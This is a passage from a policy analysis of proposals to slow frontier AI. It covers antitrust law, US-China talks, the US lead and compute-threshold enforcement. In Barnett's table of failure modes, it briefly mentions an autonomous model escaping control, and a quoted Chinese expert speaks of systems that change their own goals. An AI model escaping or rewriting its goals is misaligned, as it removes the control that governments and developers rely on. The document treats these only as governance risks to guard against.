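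The zeros in the table also assume that a player who slows down alone loses everything. If it kept most of its lead, slowing down alone might be worth 2, more than the 1 each player gets if both race. In the stag hunt, slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

### Whether companies need permission to slow down

A slowdown is easier to enforce among companies because a government can penalise all those on its territory. According to Financial Express, each company may prefer a more cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious one.

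David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, thinks the companies are making excuses. The day after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sacks replied "go ahead". He argued in the post, quoted in Townhall (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He said slowing down would also be good business, since customers want predictable models and the companies would face huge liability for a damaging cyberattack. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel.

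Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since delayed some of their own work. His claim about a duopoly is more doubtful. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped in September, Google might have been in the lead by Christmas.

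Sacks also told the companies that they could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. But an agreement creates the legal problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A company that loses a private lawsuit under it pays three times the damage it caused.

No court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI research, but older cases suggest that the companies are right to be nervous:

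- In 1969 the US Justice Department sued four carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. They settled without a trial.
- In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already chosen competition.
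- In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

The carmakers' agreements made the public less safe. AI developers could argue that theirs would make the public safer, but the engineers also defended themselves on safety grounds and lost. A joint limit on how fast models improve would therefore be legally risky without help from the government. Common safety tests and shared warnings about dangerous behaviour would carry much less legal risk because they restrict competition less.

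The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from lobbying together for a law, even one that restricts competition. Executives who want everyone to slow down therefore have a legal reason to ask Congress for a rule instead of making a private deal, which could violate the Act.

Congress could pass the antitrust exemption that Amodei wants. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, though an agreement to do less research would be a new use of it. An exemption would need limits to answer Sacks's worry about a cartel. For example, it could expire after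 a year, exclude discussion of prices and let officials attend the meetings.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No court can fine the United States or China for racing to develop frontier AI, so each government would have to want a slowdown and believe that the other was complying with the agreement.

Neither the United States nor China currently says it wants a slowdown. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He later said that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, says US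 laboratories must stay ahead because they are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

Xi talks more about cooperation. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is not an offer to slow down, and prominent Chinese experts oppose a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a Hong Kong forum that discussed the essays Amodei and Altman published on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development mattered most and that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese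 institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. The experts were not announcing government policy, but their position resembles Trump's in accepting some safety rules without slowing development.

The US and Chinese governments began formal talks in September. On the 20th, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi approved the system that week and set up a regular dialogue. By mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

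Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen summit that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned no specific military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Biden and Xi made a similar but narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024.

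Bessent had said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides scheduled the next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no agreement from that session has been reported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

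The talks have not yet produced any limits on research. A warning channel could still help during an accident, and officials who use it may learn to trust each other. But the competition continues, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

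Kumari summarises a range of agreements with China that Amodei has proposed. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thinks a deal to slow AI development substantially would be much harder still, because each side could gain so much by cheating. Any deal would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating could not give one side a decisive military advantage.

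### Whether a slower United States would lose its lead

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down too if American developers did, because they train on the answers of American models, copy methods that Americans have already tested, and read American research. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not draw on American work.

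Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, with both advancing at the same pace, and then halves its own pace. If Chinese developers maintain theirs, they close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after 14 months. If they slow by a quarter because they have less American work to copy, catching up takes 28 months.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept developing models but released them later, the true gap might grow, because Chinese developers would have to wait for new models to copy. Delaying releases would not slow American research, though. The estimate also depends on a guess about how well Chinese developers would have done without American models to follow.

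The argument that a country loses its lead by slowing down looks weak when applied to modest measures. The AI Futures Project estimated that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the main stages of automation by two to five months, which is less than the American lead. That reasoning doesn't extend to a pause of several years. Amodei thinks the size of the US lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves, and he wants tighter chip controls to widen it. The United States starts with a large advantage, since it has about 74 per cent of the world's computing power, according to a White House report that Kumari cites.

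The value of the lead is also open to question. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Factories, energy and alliances also matter in a war. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of them, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

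If the leader stops completely, the frontier does not advance until the runner-up reaches it. A company that stops alone therefore delays progress by a few months at most. The United States would delay it by about half a year, after which progress would continue at China's unaided pace. Stopping alone would do more harm than good only if having the wrong country in the lead is a bigger danger than forgoing those extra months of safety research. Trump and Bessent seem to think it is. People who mainly fear losing control of AI have less reason to agree, because an uncontrolled system would be dangerous whoever built it.

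### How governments could lose the option

A slowdown lasting years would need an agreement that rivals could check. Barnett asks whether governments that wanted such an agreement in the future would still be able to enforce it. He assumes a strict set of rules:

- Countries prohibit training above a compute threshold.
- They move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- Equipment in those data centres detects prohibited training.
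- Governments track every new chip from the factory.
- They restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective.
- Each country lets the others verify all this.

People could keep using existing models. Barnett lists 15 ways the system could become unworkable and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
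| Control of hardware | None | Existing chips spread too widely to track; too many factories make new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring |
| Value of the threshold | Training becomes more efficient; new methods need far less of it | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; its weights get out; an autonomous model escapes | None | None |
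| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; world politics makes a deal harder | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |

Most of the obstacles to a slowdown today are in the right-hand column. A new government can resist lobbyists or accept inspectors, but nobody can undo the discovery of a more efficient way to train a model. Nor can a country prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Political delay therefore does harm that a later change of policy may not reverse.

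Verification is difficult because monitoring equipment would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without exposing trade secrets, and withstand tampering by a government. Barnett describes the existing methods as early work. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but they would then also lose the use of existing models. A country might also refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres, even if it had hidden nothing there.

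Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those inspectors mostly counted missiles, launchers and warheads. AI inspectors could count chips in a similar way and use satellite images and electricity records to look for hidden sites, but they would also have to know what the chips were computing.

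### How a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the law prohibits training runs above 10^25 operations, the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill, and a model takes 50 times that amount, 5 × 10^26, to train today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 3.6 years (the solution to 3^*t* = 50). If it improves sixtyfold a year, that would take just under one year.

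| Computation the model needs today | Limit | Time at threefold a year | Time at sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| 10^28 | 10^25 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^21 | 11 years | 3 years |

The first row concerns a model as capable as today's, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. The second row assumes that the first truly dangerous model would take 10^28 operations at today's efficiency, so the threshold would last longer. The limit in the last row is roughly the number of operations one powerful gaming chip could perform in a year, ignoring memory constraints. Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably be impossible by the time such a chip could train a dangerous model.

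These rates are very uncertain. Barnett takes the range of three to sixty from several studies, and researchers can't measure the rate directly because capability has no natural unit. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation required for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or slightly less than threefold a year, with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months. In the first example, that margin would mean a wait of about two and a third to six and a half years.

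Past rates may also be a poor guide to progress under a slowdown. Companies found many of these improvements by running large experiments, which the rules would restrict. But AI systems that can do research themselves would speed progress up, even if every human researcher obeyed the rules.

A government can lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but it must then monitor more people. About 800 of the chips described earlier could perform 10^25 operations in a year. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks already objects that 10^25 is too low and says Anthropic is lobbying for it although frontier models take about 10^27. At 10^25, a start-up that adapted a modest open model might face the same rules as Anthropic. He has a point about the burden, but a threshold of 10^27 would exempt today's frontier models, either immediately or soon. Lawmakers could reduce the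 conflict by requiring registration at a low threshold and imposing costly duties only at a higher one.

Barnett's analysis is more favourable to government control than its title suggests. A few factories make almost all the most advanced chips, and large data centres hold most of them. Even if a secret developer needed only 1,000 chips, this concentration would make them harder to get unnoticed. That protection is weakening because smaller countries are buying more chips and smugglers are moving others, but Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding old ones.

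A slowdown may not have to last long either. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research. The 10^25 threshold in the example would last longer than that if the compute needed for training fell threefold a year, but it would fail halfway through a two-year slowdown if the compute fell sixtyfold a year. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A short slowdown would help only if researchers made enough progress on safety before it ended.

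Barnett explains how governments could lose control but does not measure how much they have already lost. He gives no probabilities or dates for the 15 developments. He accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. This uncertainty is a weak argument for an immediate halt but a better one for his more modest proposals, such as tracking chips and making developers report what their models can do, which would be useful even if governments were losing control slowly.
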